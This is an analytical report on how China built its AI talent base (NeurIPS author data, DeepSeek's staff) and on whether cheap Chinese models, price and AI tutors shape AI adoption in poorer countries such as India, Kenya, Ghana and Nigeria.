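The latest enrolment rate comes from China's official education statistics, *2025 年全国教育事业发展统计公报* (2026), and the earlier one can be derived from Xinhua's *China delivering world's largest high-quality education system* (2026). The doctorate figures come from ITIF (2025), an American think tank. The Shanghai ranking figures come from Times Higher Education's *Results of the 2016 Academic Ranking of World Universities (published 15 August)* (2016) and ShanghaiRanking (2026). Tsinghua's positions come from Latin Post's *China's Academic Revolution* (2026) and Times Higher Education's *Top universities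 in China 2027*.

China passed the United States in these doctorates in 2007, and by 2022 it awarded about 50% more. China has four times as many people, so it still awarded only a little over a third as many per head. *Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* (2026), from NCSES, the American government's statistical agency for science, shows a smaller lead, with 53,000 Chinese science and engineering doctorates in 2022 and 45,000 American ones in 2023. China's total is likely to keep growing, because 201,600 people began a doctorate there in 2025 and 112,900 finished one.

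"Graduate" covers a wide range of education in China. In 2025 about 11 million people completed a regular undergraduate or vocational college course, and just over half of them attended vocational colleges that don't award bachelor's degrees.

The rise in the rankings mostly shows that Chinese universities publish much more research. Mainland institutions took nine of the top ten places in the 2026 Nature Index, which counts papers in leading journals (Shi, 2026, *China's Zhejiang University tops Harvard in Nature Index world academic rankings*). But rankings are a poor predictor of which countries build AI models. Germany and Italy have 52 universities in the Shanghai top 500 between them, and neither has an AI company that rivals the leading Chinese ones. India has none in the top 500, yet Sarvam trained a large model there from scratch.

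### Four rich provinces and everyone else

The four areas that represent China in PISA have about 14% of its people and are among its richest. The choice of provinces probably has a large effect on the scores. China's average in mathematics rose from 531 in 2015 to 591 in 2018, when Zhejiang replaced Guangdong. Replacing one province can't explain all of the 60-point rise, but better schooling can't either, because schools don't improve that much in three years.

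Most adults had less schooling than these results suggest. Huanqiu's *增加受教育年限提升人才红利*, a Chinese news article, puts the average for people aged 16 to 59 at 11.3 years in 2025, equivalent to leaving partway through the last year of senior high school. Schooling differs greatly between generations. Yicai Global's *Academic High School Admissions Nearly Double to 61% in China Since 2001* (2025) reports that only 32% of those who finished middle school in 2001, now aged about 40, went on to an academic high school, compared with 61% in 2024. In *Invisible China* (2020), Scott Rozelle and Natalie Hell estimated that only about 30% of the workforce had any high school education in 2015, and that people from the countryside had the least.

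China therefore reached the top of the AI supply chain while most of its workers had not been to high school. India also built an advanced industry despite low average attainment. China differs from India mainly in how many highly trained people it produces and, more recently, in how many of them it keeps.

### Where AI researchers study and work

The best data on leading AI researchers come from NeurIPS, the field's most prestigious academic conference. The think tank MacroPolo sampled papers from the 2019 and 2022 conferences and traced where their authors had studied and worked. The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers from 2025, with almost 4,000 authors. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives more detail on the earlier rounds.

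| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | nearly half | 51% |
| Worked or studied at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Worked or studied at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, stayed in China | 37% | 58% | 68% |

Training more researchers and keeping more of them in China contributed about equally to the rise in the share of authors at Chinese institutions. In 2019, 29% of authors had a Chinese first degree and 37% of those were in China, which gives 11% of all authors (0.29 × 0.37). That matches the share at Chinese institutions, so almost everyone there had studied in China. If China had trained more researchers but kept the same proportion, its share in 2025 would have been about 19% (0.51 × 0.37). If it had kept a larger proportion but trained no more, its share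 would have been about 20% (0.29 × 0.68). Retention depends more on jobs, pay and American visa policy than on schools.

Judging countries by their NeurIPS papers probably overstates China's position. Chinese universities often require papers at top conferences for promotion, while many of the best American researchers work for companies that publish little.

Chinese researchers who had already settled in the United States mostly stayed there. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025. Only ten had moved to China, but one of them was Yang Zhilin, who studied at Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon and then founded Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models.

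### Who built DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, surprised investors in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model that competed with the best American ones. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers, using OpenAlex, a catalogue that records the institution each author gives on a publication. Of the 201 people whose affiliations they could find, 111 (55%) had only ever been at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at an American one at some point.

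Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors, and the result is almost the same. Of the 271 authors with known histories, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers in China. The share was lower in the core team of 31 people who worked on all seven papers, where only ten had never had an affiliation abroad.

The Economist reports that none of R1's core contributors had a foreign degree, which seems to contradict this. Both can be true, because a visiting student or an intern may publish from an American university without taking a degree there. In the first study, 31 of the 49 researchers with American affiliations had them for only a year.

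The share trained wholly in China may also be higher than these studies suggest, because OpenAlex can confuse people who have the same name. Zegart and Johnston list DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among researchers who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although published accounts have him studying at Zhejiang University and making his career in China. Such mistakes could also partly explain why authors with American ties had far more citations than their colleagues. A young engineer whose record is mixed up with that of an older professor in New York would seem both well travelled and highly cited. In addition, 85 of the 356 authors have no known history, and many of them are probably recent Chinese graduates with few publications. Not all the authors are researchers, however, as the paper on DeepSeek's V3 model also credits 30 people for labelling data and 17 for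 business and compliance work.

Somewhat more than half of DeepSeek's authors seem to have trained wholly in China, and nearly all did at least part of their training or work there. China can now educate people to build advanced models without sending them abroad, though the core team may have learned a good deal from colleagues who had spent time abroad.

### Do universities make regions richer?

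Universities might do more for a country by making the rest of the economy more productive than by training AI researchers. *The Economic Impact of Universities* (Valero and Van Reenen, 2018) examined this wider effect using the founding dates and locations of nearly 15,000 universities in about 1,500 regions of 78 countries. Rich regions have more universities, but they may have built them because they were rich, so the paper tested whether a region grew faster than its own long-run trend in the years after it gained universities.

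A 10% increase in the number of universities in a region, from ten to eleven in a typical case, was associated with about 0.4% higher income per person five years later. Neighbouring regions gained as well. Past growth did not predict where new universities opened, which makes it less likely that growth caused the openings. The estimate falls by about half when regions are compared only with others in the same country in the same years.

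Valero and Van Reenen call their results "suggestive rather than definitive". A regional government that opens a university may also build a motorway in the same decade, and their method can't separate the effects of the two. Settling the matter would take something close to random variation in which regions get universities, which they didn't have. Their main analysis leaves out China before 1970, when the Cultural Revolution closed its universities, and including those years lowers the estimate by about a third.

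Even taken at face value, the effect is small beside China's growth. If every region tripled its number of universities, income would be about 5% higher (3^0.047 ≈ 1.05), or about 12% higher if the estimated benefit from other regions' universities is included. Income per person in China has grown more than fivefold since 2000. But the study counts Tsinghua and a new provincial college as one university each, so it may miss much of what the best universities contribute. In the United States and the richest countries of western Europe, regions seemed to gain more when a larger share of their universities awarded doctorates. Valero and Van Reenen found no such pattern elsewhere, which suggests that research universities matter most for growth in countries near the technological frontier.

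### Companies, money and policy

Chinese universities were producing AI researchers well before China had a leading AI industry. Twelve years after China overtook the United States in science and engineering doctorates, only 11% of NeurIPS authors were at Chinese institutions, because most of the authors who had studied in China had left. The work available in China was part of what changed afterwards.

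Foreign companies provided some of that work early on. The Stanford Review, a student publication, argues that the influential AI papers from China in the 2010s came from Microsoft's research lab there. They included the 2016 paper on ResNet, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. The lab gave Chinese graduates experience leading research without emigrating, much as foreign chip companies did for engineers in Penang.

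China's size gave its companies customers and money. It has more than a billion internet users, and the main American chatbots are not available there. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance could fund AI research with profits from shopping, games and advertising. DeepSeek's money came from Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export in 2022. China now spends slightly more on research and development than the United States, $1,028 billion against $1,009 billion after adjusting for price differences, according to NCSES's *Discovery*.

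The state has supported both universities and companies. Yicai Global's *China Poured USD539 Billion Into Higher Education Over the Past Four Years* reports public funding for universities from 2021 to 2024. MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* describes how the government's 2017 AI strategy promised good pay to scientists who came home. One current scheme offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), plus research grants and help with housing. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. Some of them might have returned without these incentives. Those who spoke to The Economist mentioned the job market and being near their families, and American suspicion of Chinese scientists has discouraged some from staying in the United States.

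A returning scientist can have a large effect by teaching. Andrew Yao, a prize-winning computer scientist trained in the United States, left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004 and started a special undergraduate class there the next year. His students received most of their training in China, and graduates of the class founded Megvii, one of China's first large AI companies.

No study has estimated how much each of these causes contributed. Schooling seems to have been necessary, since DeepSeek could have done little with profits or chips without engineers. But the same graduates contributed much to American AI and little to China's until Chinese employers could offer them comparable work.

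### Who gains from AI inside China

Building AI models employs very few people directly. DeepSeek's seven papers credit 356 people, while Chinese universities and colleges produced about 12.2 million graduates in 2025, including those with postgraduate degrees. Any wider benefit has to come from firms that use AI.

Those benefits have gone disproportionately to firms that were already big or productive, according to research the World Bank cites. This is plausible because a factory that already photographs and records its defects can train a camera to find them, while a workshop with paper records has to digitise them first.

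Location probably reinforces the advantage. Alibaba and DeepSeek are in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang, and Moonshot is in Beijing. Nearby firms can hire people with AI experience and have fast connections and many possible suppliers. The government has encouraged companies to build data centres in poorer western provinces, where land and electricity are cheaper, but a finished data centre employs few people.

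Young Chinese workers face a difficult job market despite their education. Unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds who were not students reached 18.9% in August 2025, shortly after that year's students graduated. Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, studied advertisements on the recruitment site Zhaopin and found in 2024 that demand had fallen in occupations highly exposed to language models, such as accounting, editing and programming. Many graduates find their first job in these occupations. But a property slump and government restrictions on technology and tutoring companies also reduced hiring in those years, so it is uncertain how much AI contributed.

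### What a smaller country could copy

A smaller country could probably train enough people to build a model. China awards about 36 science and engineering doctorates a year per million people. At that rate, a country of 30 million would award about 1,100 a year across all scientific fields. DeepSeek credited 148 people for research and engineering on V3, so a few years of graduates might be enough, if the country could keep them.

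Paying for the attempt would be harder. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $6 million, but Zegart and Johnston report expert estimates of closer to half a billion dollars for all the computing, which is about two years' budget for India's national AI programme. China can also tolerate failures, because many of its companies are trying to build leading models and only a few need to succeed. A small country might have the money for one attempt, and without a large home market its company would have to find customers abroad from the start.

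Other parts of China's approach are cheaper to copy. A government could fund a few strong doctoral programmes, offer emigrants good reasons to return, and encourage foreign companies to open laboratories that train local staff. The people trained or recruited in these ways could adapt existing models to local needs, which the World Bank says costs far less than building new ones. It also finds that AI-related activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, is only slightly lower in middle-income countries than in rich ones, so many middle-income countries already have developers who could do this work. These developers depend on others to publish the models, though, and the World Bank reports that the share of notable new models that are open has been falling since 2020.

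## DeepSeek and its rivals: whether poorer markets choose cheaper models

Chinese companies give away many of their models and charge little for the rest. People who make the schooling argument often add that price decides what poorer markets buy. If so, these models should be leading there. They have spread quickly among African developers, but the evidence on ordinary chatbot users is less clear. DeepSeek's biggest shares outside China are in countries where people can't easily get ChatGPT, and in India some of the most generous free offers have come from American companies.

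### Where people use DeepSeek

Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek had 89% of the AI market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia at the end of 2025. Its estimates for Africa are much lower, though press reports of them differ. Criddle (2026), in *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west*, gives 18% for Ethiopia and 17% for Zimbabwe, while others put several African countries at 11–14%. Even so, Microsoft thinks use of DeepSeek is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions.

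Low incomes can't explain this ranking. DeepSeek's share is two to three times as large in Russia and Belarus as in Ethiopia, which is far poorer. American AI services are blocked or restricted in six of the ten countries where DeepSeek's share is largest (China, Belarus, Cuba, Russia, Iran and Syria), so its high share there is hardly evidence that people choose it for its price.

DeepSeek can also have a large market share but very few users. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) notes that few people in Belarus and Cuba use AI. In a country with the Global South's average adoption rate of 14.1%, an 18% share for DeepSeek would amount to about 2.5% of working-age people.

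According to ClickOrlando, DeepSeek's share was often high where it was the default chatbot on widely sold phones from Huawei and other Chinese companies. Price may still matter there, but the price of the phone could matter more than that of the chatbot. Microsoft also mentions partnerships with African telecom companies, and that DeepSeek's chatbot is free and needs no credit card. This free access comes closest to supporting the claim about price, though ChatGPT also has a free version, which was less generous than DeepSeek's in early 2025.

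Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and the company's researchers believe that cheap Chinese AI has helped bring in new users. Total usage figures don't clearly show this. Between the first and second halves of 2025, AI use grew by about 8% in both the Global South and the Global North, although hardly anyone in North America or Europe was using DeepSeek. Growth in the South might have been slower without DeepSeek, or most of its users might otherwise have chosen another chatbot.

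A better test would compare people with similar incomes in a country where ChatGPT is available, some of whose phones came with DeepSeek installed. If DeepSeek's share were high only among people with those phones, pre-installation would be the more likely explanation.

### What nobody can count

Bright Simons, an analyst at the Ghanaian think tank IMANI, told the Financial Times that there was no "scientifically rigorous way" to determine whether DeepSeek was pulling ahead in Africa. He has a good case, because Microsoft has to infer what phone users do. DeepSeek comes pre-installed on phones, so Microsoft's estimates of its use could be too low.

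Use of open-weight models is even harder to count, because a company can run one inside its own product. A Ugandan farmer who asks the Sunflower service about coffee is using Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and may never have heard of it. Such use doesn't appear in any company's national figures.

Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells AI services. Smith used the findings to argue that development banks should help pay for data centres and electricity in Africa, and said state subsidies let Chinese companies undercut American ones.

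Simons doesn't dispute that cost matters. He told the newspaper that Africans use open models because they can't afford very expensive systems, and that these include Llama, from the American company Meta, as well as Chinese models. He also mentioned small African-built models such as InkubaLM, so on his account China is one of several sources of cheap, open models.

### Developers choose differently from chatbot users

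Developers in a country can favor different models from other users. Microsoft found minimal use of DeepSeek in South Korea, but Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, reports that 49.3% of the 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published between January and August 2026 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, were built on Chinese ones. American models accounted for 35.9%. The Chinese share had been 1.2% in 2023. South Korea is a rich country, so a preference for Chinese models among developers is not limited to poor countries.

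A programmer in Seoul or Nairobi can sensibly use ChatGPT all day for good answers and still build products on Qwen. Product builders often want to change the model, run it locally or keep customers' data private, and the leading American companies don't let anyone download their best models.

Worldwide figures show the same shift among developers. *Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (Xinhua, 2026), from China's state news agency, cites a New York Times analysis of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to about 400 models. Chinese models accounted for roughly half of use there, up from less than a quarter a year earlier. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) reports that developers have made more than 150,000 modified versions of Qwen, compared with 83,000 of Google's models. Both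 measures probably overstate how widely Chinese models are used. OpenRouter attracts people who like to compare suppliers, while large firms tend to buy directly from one. The count of modified versions includes abandoned student experiments and gives them the same weight as successful products.

The development of Sunflower, which gives farmers weather forecasts and crop advice in more than 30 Ugandan languages, suggests that African developers choose models on practical grounds. allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026) reports that its developers also tested models from Meta and Google, and found that Qwen understood the languages better. For newer work, according to Munga, they used Google's open-weight Gemma. Its small versions cost about as much to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run, fit on a phone, and can handle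 speech, which helps where many people don't read. If the developers had been loyal to China, or had considered only the cost of training, they would have had no reason to switch from Qwen to Gemma.

Practical help also matters. 国际在线's *非洲的开发者们更愿意使用中国AI模型* (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster's summary of New York Times reporting, says that Chinese companies offer African developers free computing credits and engineering advice. Many of the developers interviewed thought American companies offered almost no local support. Free credits lower the price of using a model, but engineering advice gives developers a reason other than price to choose it.

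### What the models cost

Companies charge developers by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, and they charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. The table gives list prices at the end of 2025, and the last column shows the cost of summarizing a contract of about 25 pages (15,000 tokens) in 1,000 tokens. The companies have since released newer models, so the table shows the spread of prices at that time rather than current prices.

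| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Cost of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | $5.00 | $25.00 | 10 cents |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | $1.75 | $14.00 | 4 cents |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.28 | $0.42 | 0.5 cents |
| GPT-5 nano (OpenAI) | $0.05 | $0.40 | 0.1 cents |

DeepSeek's model cost about a twentieth as much as the most expensive one, but OpenAI's smallest model, GPT-5 nano, cost even less. It is weaker than DeepSeek's model but good enough for sorting emails or pulling dates out of a form. American companies therefore also compete at the bottom of the market. Xinhua's *Chinese AI firms support local large language model development in emerging markets* (2026) gives DeepSeek's prices as $0.27 and $1.10, which match its price list from early 2025.

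The cost of a job depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price of each token. Some models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for them. Michael Michie, who runs a Kenyan AI company, told Xinhua that Chinese models use fewer tokens for some tasks. Many models also break text in Amharic or Burmese into several times as many tokens as the same text in English, so an Ethiopian firm can pay more to summarise a letter in Amharic than a British firm pays to summarise the same letter in English.

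Running an open-weight model also costs money. Suppose a firm rents a suitable chip for $2 an hour, or about $1,460 a month. DeepSeek's own service charges about half a cent per contract, so the firm would have to summarise about 320,000 contracts a month before renting the chip became cheaper. If the alternative were the most expensive model in the table, it would have to summarise fewer than 15,000. A small firm that runs its own model is therefore probably paying for privacy or for the freedom to modify the model.

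张 (2026) reports in *中国AI模型在非洲市场获青睐* that the Kenyan entrepreneur Sentai Simons used a Chinese open model to build a search tool for about a million legal documents. Developing and maintaining it cost about $25,000, and Simons estimated that using a commercial American model such as Claude might have cost more than $1 million. If each document had 10,000 tokens, having Claude Opus 4.5 read them all once would have cost about $50,000. His estimate must therefore include far longer documents, many repeated readings or several years of use. The saving is probably real, but a fair comparison would also include a cheap American model.

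Most people who pay for AI buy a monthly subscription, and the standard American price is about $20. The table compares the annual price, $240, with national income per person in 2024.

| Country | Income per person | Subscription as a share of income |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about $83,700 | 0.3% |
| Vietnam | $4,490 | 5.3% |
| India | about $2,650 | 9.1% |

Exporters can afford premium chatbots, but most shopkeepers and students can't. An average American earns the price of a year's subscription in a day, and an average Indian in 33 days. The people who would use AI at work, however, tend to be in industries that earn more. The Philippine outsourcing industry earns about $21,300 per worker and India's technology industry about $53,000, so a subscription for each worker would cost them about 1.1% and 0.5% of revenue.

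### How much demand responds to price

Two studies of developers differ widely on how much price affects the use of AI models. *State of AI* (2025), by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, compared different models and found that a 10% lower price was associated with less than 1% more use. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), by Mert Demirer and colleagues, examined changes in the price of the same model and estimated that a 10% cut raises its use by slightly more than 10% in the short run.

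The second approach is more convincing. Better models usually cost more, so a comparison across models mixes the deterrent effect of high prices with the appeal of high quality. These effects can nearly cancel out even if customers care a lot about both price and quality.

Price was still far from decisive in 2025. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, despite costing six times as much as open models on average and performing only modestly better. Customers may have valued the better performance highly, distrusted Chinese suppliers or not bothered to switch. Use of Chinese models on OpenRouter later rose, which suggests that some of this reluctance has faded.

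None of these studies estimates how people in poor countries specifically respond to price. The closest evidence comes from other products and suggests that the step from free to almost free matters most. For *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?* (2010), Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas varied the price of mosquito nets at Kenyan clinics for pregnant women. Raising the price from nothing to 60 US cents cut the share of women who took a net by 60 percentage points. The comparison with chatbots is imperfect, and many people can already get some version of a chatbot free. But if demand for AI is at all similar, halving the price of a $20 subscription would bring in far fewer people than offering a good free plan that needs no payment card.

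### Free premium plans in India

American companies seem to have reached the same conclusion in India. In July 2025 the search company Perplexity and the phone company Airtel offered about 360 million Airtel customers a free year of Perplexity's paid plan. In August OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go, a plan with fewer features than its standard subscription, for 399 rupees (about $4.50) a month. Customers could pay without a credit card through UPI, India's instant payment system. That autumn Google and the phone company Jio offered eligible customers 18 free months of Google's paid plan, and OpenAI made Go free for a year.

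OpenAI said that its number of paying Indian subscribers more than doubled in the month after Go went on sale. The effect on revenue depends on how many existing subscribers switched to the cheaper plan. If 100 customers had been paying 1,999 rupees and another 100 joined at 399, revenue would rise by 20%. If all 200 chose the cheaper plan, it would fall by 60%. A company might accept lower revenue to get hundreds of millions of people into the habit of using its product before its rivals do.

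A buyer can be very sensitive to price and still choose a closed American model. Smith complained to the Financial Times about subsidised Chinese prices, but a free year of ChatGPT is also subsidised, by OpenAI's investors instead of a government. Market shares in poor countries are therefore weak evidence of what people there would choose if every company's prices covered its costs. The first free years of ChatGPT Go were due to end in November 2026, and the number of people who start paying will be better evidence of how much users value the service.

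The offers could also help to test the schooling argument, because they made a good model free for a very large number of Indians with very different schooling. If those who learned more at school gain much more from AI than their neighbours on the same free plan, the model's price can't explain the difference.

### When the cheap answer costs more

A buyer should care about the cost of a correct answer, and part of that is the cost of checking. Take an invented case in which a premium model charges $0.10 per answer and is right 95% of the time, while a cheap one charges $0.01 and is right 85% of the time. Someone checks every answer, throws away the wrong ones and asks again. On average,

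cost per correct answer = (price + checking cost) / share correct.

If a check costs $0.20, the premium model comes to 0.30/0.95, or about $0.32, and the cheap one to 0.21/0.85, or about $0.25. The cheap model wins. If a check costs $2, the figures are $2.21 and $2.36, and the premium model wins, because each wrong answer now wastes an expensive check. To find where the choice switches, let c be the checking cost and set the two equal:

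(0.10 + c)/0.95 = (0.01 + c)/0.85

which gives c ≈ $0.76.

Wages alone could put two firms on opposite sides of that line. A six-minute check costs $2 if the checker earns $20 an hour, but $0.20 if the checker earns $2 an hour. A firm in Kampala might therefore be right to buy the cheap model for the same job that a firm in London should give to the premium one, and its choice would not suggest a lack of ambition.

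That holds only if the checker is competent. A slow reader who needs half an hour per answer costs $1 per answer even at $2 an hour, which is enough to make the premium model the better choice. A checker who misses mistakes is worse. Suppose the six-minute checker on $2 an hour overlooks half the wrong answers, and each missed error costs the firm $5, perhaps for a wrong delivery. The checker then misses 2.5 mistakes per 100 answers from the premium model and 7.5 from the cheap one.

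| Checker | Premium model, cost per correct answer | Cheap model, cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled, $2 an hour, six minutes | $0.32 | $0.25 |
| Skilled, $20 an hour, six minutes | $2.21 | $2.36 |
| Slow but accurate, $2 an hour, 30 minutes | $1.16 | $1.19 |
| Misses half the mistakes, $2 an hour, six minutes | $0.45 | $0.69 |

In the last row, the premium model is the better choice whenever a missed mistake costs more than about $1.11. Cheap models suit people who check output well. People who check badly have the most reason to pay for a better model but will often be the least able to afford it, so skills and price are linked obstacles for poorer countries.

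The example has limits. Weaker business owners in Kenya lost money with GPT-4, one of the best models of its time, so a premium model doesn't make up for poor judgement when the task is broad. The result also depends heavily on how much worse the cheap model is. If it were right 94% of the time instead of 85%, the premium model would be worth buying only when checking cost more than $8.45, rather than $0.76. For most everyday tasks, a firm with a competent checker would then have no reason to pay for the premium model.

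### Whether cheap models hold back upgrading

Estimates of the quality gap between open and closed models have shrunk quickly. *An Open Door*, a paper from about mid-2025 by the American think tank CSIS, put open models roughly 15 months behind. Later that year the research group Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about three months, using a combined score from many tests. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are still some months behind. Michie told Xinhua that Chinese models now handle the same complex tasks as frontier models.

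A delay of a few months hardly matters compared with the 20 years by which poorer countries trailed richer ones in computers and the internet. But the delay is longer for many African developers, because the best open models need several expensive chips to run. Kenya has few of these chips, so firms there often have to use smaller, weaker versions or send their data to a company abroad.

Falling prices make the delay matter less. GPT-4 cost $60 per million tokens of output when OpenAI released it in March 2023. By August 2025, GPT-5 nano did better on most tests for $0.40. The price fell 150-fold in 29 months, or roughly eightfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs a dollar today, too much for a small workshop, would cost about 12 cents in a year and less than 2 cents in two. A country that can't afford the best model would usually wait a year or two for an equally good one it can afford.

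A year could still matter to an exporter whose rivals already have the better tool. But a subscription is a trivial expense for exporters. Programming agents that work for hours can cost far more than $20 a month, so heavy users may notice the difference, especially where engineers' wages are low. For most exporters, the greater risk in choosing a Chinese model is losing customers. Australia, Germany and the United States have sought to limit the use of DeepSeek over alleged security risks, and Microsoft has banned its staff from using it. An Indian firm that handles an American bank's records may find that the bank won't accept DeepSeek at any price. Running the model on the firm's own computers keeps the data out of China, though a cautious client might refuse that too.

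How well a model handles the local language can matter more than its price or a few months' lag. Microsoft reports that ChatGPT's free model once scored 16 on South Korea's university entrance exam, while GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. The share of working-age South Koreans using AI rose from 25.9% to 30.7% in the second half of 2025, while DeepSeek remained marginal there. Better Korean explains only part of the rise, because a viral craze for AI-made pictures and new government policies also contributed. Models improved in Japanese too. In Microsoft's figures, the gap between English and Japanese scores on a broad test of knowledge fell from 20 percentage points with GPT-3.5 to 9 with GPT-4o, and on a harder version GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English.

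These languages have huge amounts of text online, which most African languages lack. For African languages without it, a modified open model may be the best option as well as the cheapest, as the Sunflower team found. The team compared only downloadable models, so its results don't show that Qwen beats the best closed ones in Luganda. The Kenyan technology expert Mbugua Njihia told Xinhua that developers can adapt an open model with relatively small datasets. They still need someone to collect recordings and translations and notice errors. Quansah (2025), in *DeepSeek R1*, welcomed that model as proof that advanced AI need not be reserved for rich countries, but added that African countries still lacked computing power, data centres and research laboratories.

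### Small AI

The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) argues that poorer countries needn't wait for all of this. It recommends "small AI", affordable tools that do a particular job and can often run on everyday devices. For example, the phone app PlantVillage Nuru identifies cassava diseases from photographs of leaves without an internet connection. CSIS cites an estimate that small language models use less than a fifth of the energy of large ones.

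Small AI is also much easier to test, because each tool has one job. Nobody can test a general chatbot in advance on every question people might ask, so each user has to judge each answer. If an agronomist checks 1,000 leaf photographs at $2 each to test an app, and 100,000 farmers then use it once, the checking costs 2 cents per farmer, and none of them needs to know plant science. The test is only useful if the photographs resemble those that farmers take, which is where the eye-screening system failed.

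This moves much of the need for skill from users to developers. The Bank says governments should invest in four foundations: connections, computing power, local data and digital skills. Job advertisements suggest that employers are already looking for people with those skills. According to the Bank, AI-related postings grew by 16% in upper-middle-income countries and 11% in lower-middle-income ones, compared with 2% in high-income countries, though the middle-income countries started from a much lower base.

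It is less certain how far small AI can move a country up the value chain. A farmer who uses it to save her cassava crop is better off but still grows the same crop. The gains would be larger if the firms that make such tools learned to sell them abroad, as Indian software companies did after starting with tedious work, or if cheaper advice let farmers grow crops that need more skill and earn more. Users also need a phone that can run the app. The World Bank finds that smartphone ownership in developing countries is well below ownership of mobile phones of any kind, so for some of the poorest users the phone is still the main expense.

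## Ghana and Nigeria: whether AI tutors can raise the schooling that AI needs

A cheap AI model is of little use to people who can't read its answers. But AI can also teach, and if it teaches well, a country's schooling is not a fixed limit on what the country can gain from AI. In trials in Ghana and Nigeria, pupils who worked with an AI tutor learned more than those who didn't. It is less clear whether such tutors help the pupils who are furthest behind. Better schooling also takes decades to reach a whole workforce.

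### What African pupils can read

The World Bank estimates that 89% of ten-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa cannot read a simple text. This figure counts every out-of-school child as unable to read (World Bank, 2022). For example, if 15% of children were out of school and 87% of pupils failed a reading test, the total would be 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.87, or about 89%. The rate was already 86% before the pandemic, so school closures explain little of it.

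Other measures give different numbers. DataFirst's *A New Era for Foundational Learning Data in Africa* (2026) reports a new estimate that only 13% of African primary pupils reach international standards across subjects. It also cites tests that volunteers gave children at home, in which four in ten could read or do basic mathematics by age ten. The tests probably differ in difficulty and in the countries they cover, but on all of them most children fall short. Governments may not realise this. In one survey, policymakers thought 58% of children read at the expected level, but about 30% did.

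Many schools also lack the basic equipment for an AI tutor. UNESCO estimates that only about a third of primary schools in sub-Saharan Africa have electricity, and fewer have internet access. Rural schools are usually the worst off. A tutor that works on a basic phone needs less equipment, but someone still has to charge the phone and pay for data.

### Rori in Ghana

Rori is a mathematics tutor that pupils use by text message on WhatsApp. Rising Academies, a network of schools, built it around more than 500 short lessons. Each lesson explains one idea and sets practice questions. A pupil who struggles gets a hint and then a worked solution. Language models let pupils write in their own words, but the lessons follow a fixed curriculum.

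Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, tested Rori in 11 of the network's schools in Ghana. They randomly assigned five of them to use it for two half-hour sessions a week during study hall. Pupils in all 11 schools took the same 35-question test in February and August 2023. Those with Rori improved by 5.1 questions on average, and the others by 2.1. The extra cost was about $5 per pupil, not counting set-up.

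The gain is large, but the evidence is weaker than the reported p < 0.001 implies. The researchers assigned whole schools to groups but analysed the 477 pupils as if each were independent. Pupils in the same school share teachers and disruptions, so 43 pupils from one school provide less information than 43 from different schools. If, for example, a tenth of the variation in pupils' progress came from differences between schools, the margin of error would more than double, and the plausible range for the benefit would run from about zero to six questions.

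About 30% of the pupils with Rori missed the final test, compared with 20% of the others, and those who missed it had started with lower scores. If they would have gained less from Rori than the pupils who took the test, the estimate is too high. The pupils who used Rori also got an extra hour of mathematics practice each week, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the extra practice.

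### After-school English in Nigeria

De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, tested Microsoft Copilot, a general chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. They chose nine public secondary schools with computer labs in Benin City, the capital of Edo State. About half the eligible pupils, who were typically 15, volunteered. A lottery assigned 657 of them to the programme and 671 to a control group that received no extra lessons.

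The programme had twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks in June and July 2024. Pupils worked in pairs at a computer. A teacher gave them an opening prompt that told Copilot to act as a tutor instead of supplying answers, then walked around to keep them on task. The teachers had three days of training beforehand, which covered the chatbot's tendency to produce false information. Power cuts and internet failures were common, but most sessions went ahead.

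Pupils who won a place scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than the control group, and 0.31 higher on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on their ordinary English exam, which covered the whole year's work, so it is less likely that the programme only prepared them for the researchers' test.

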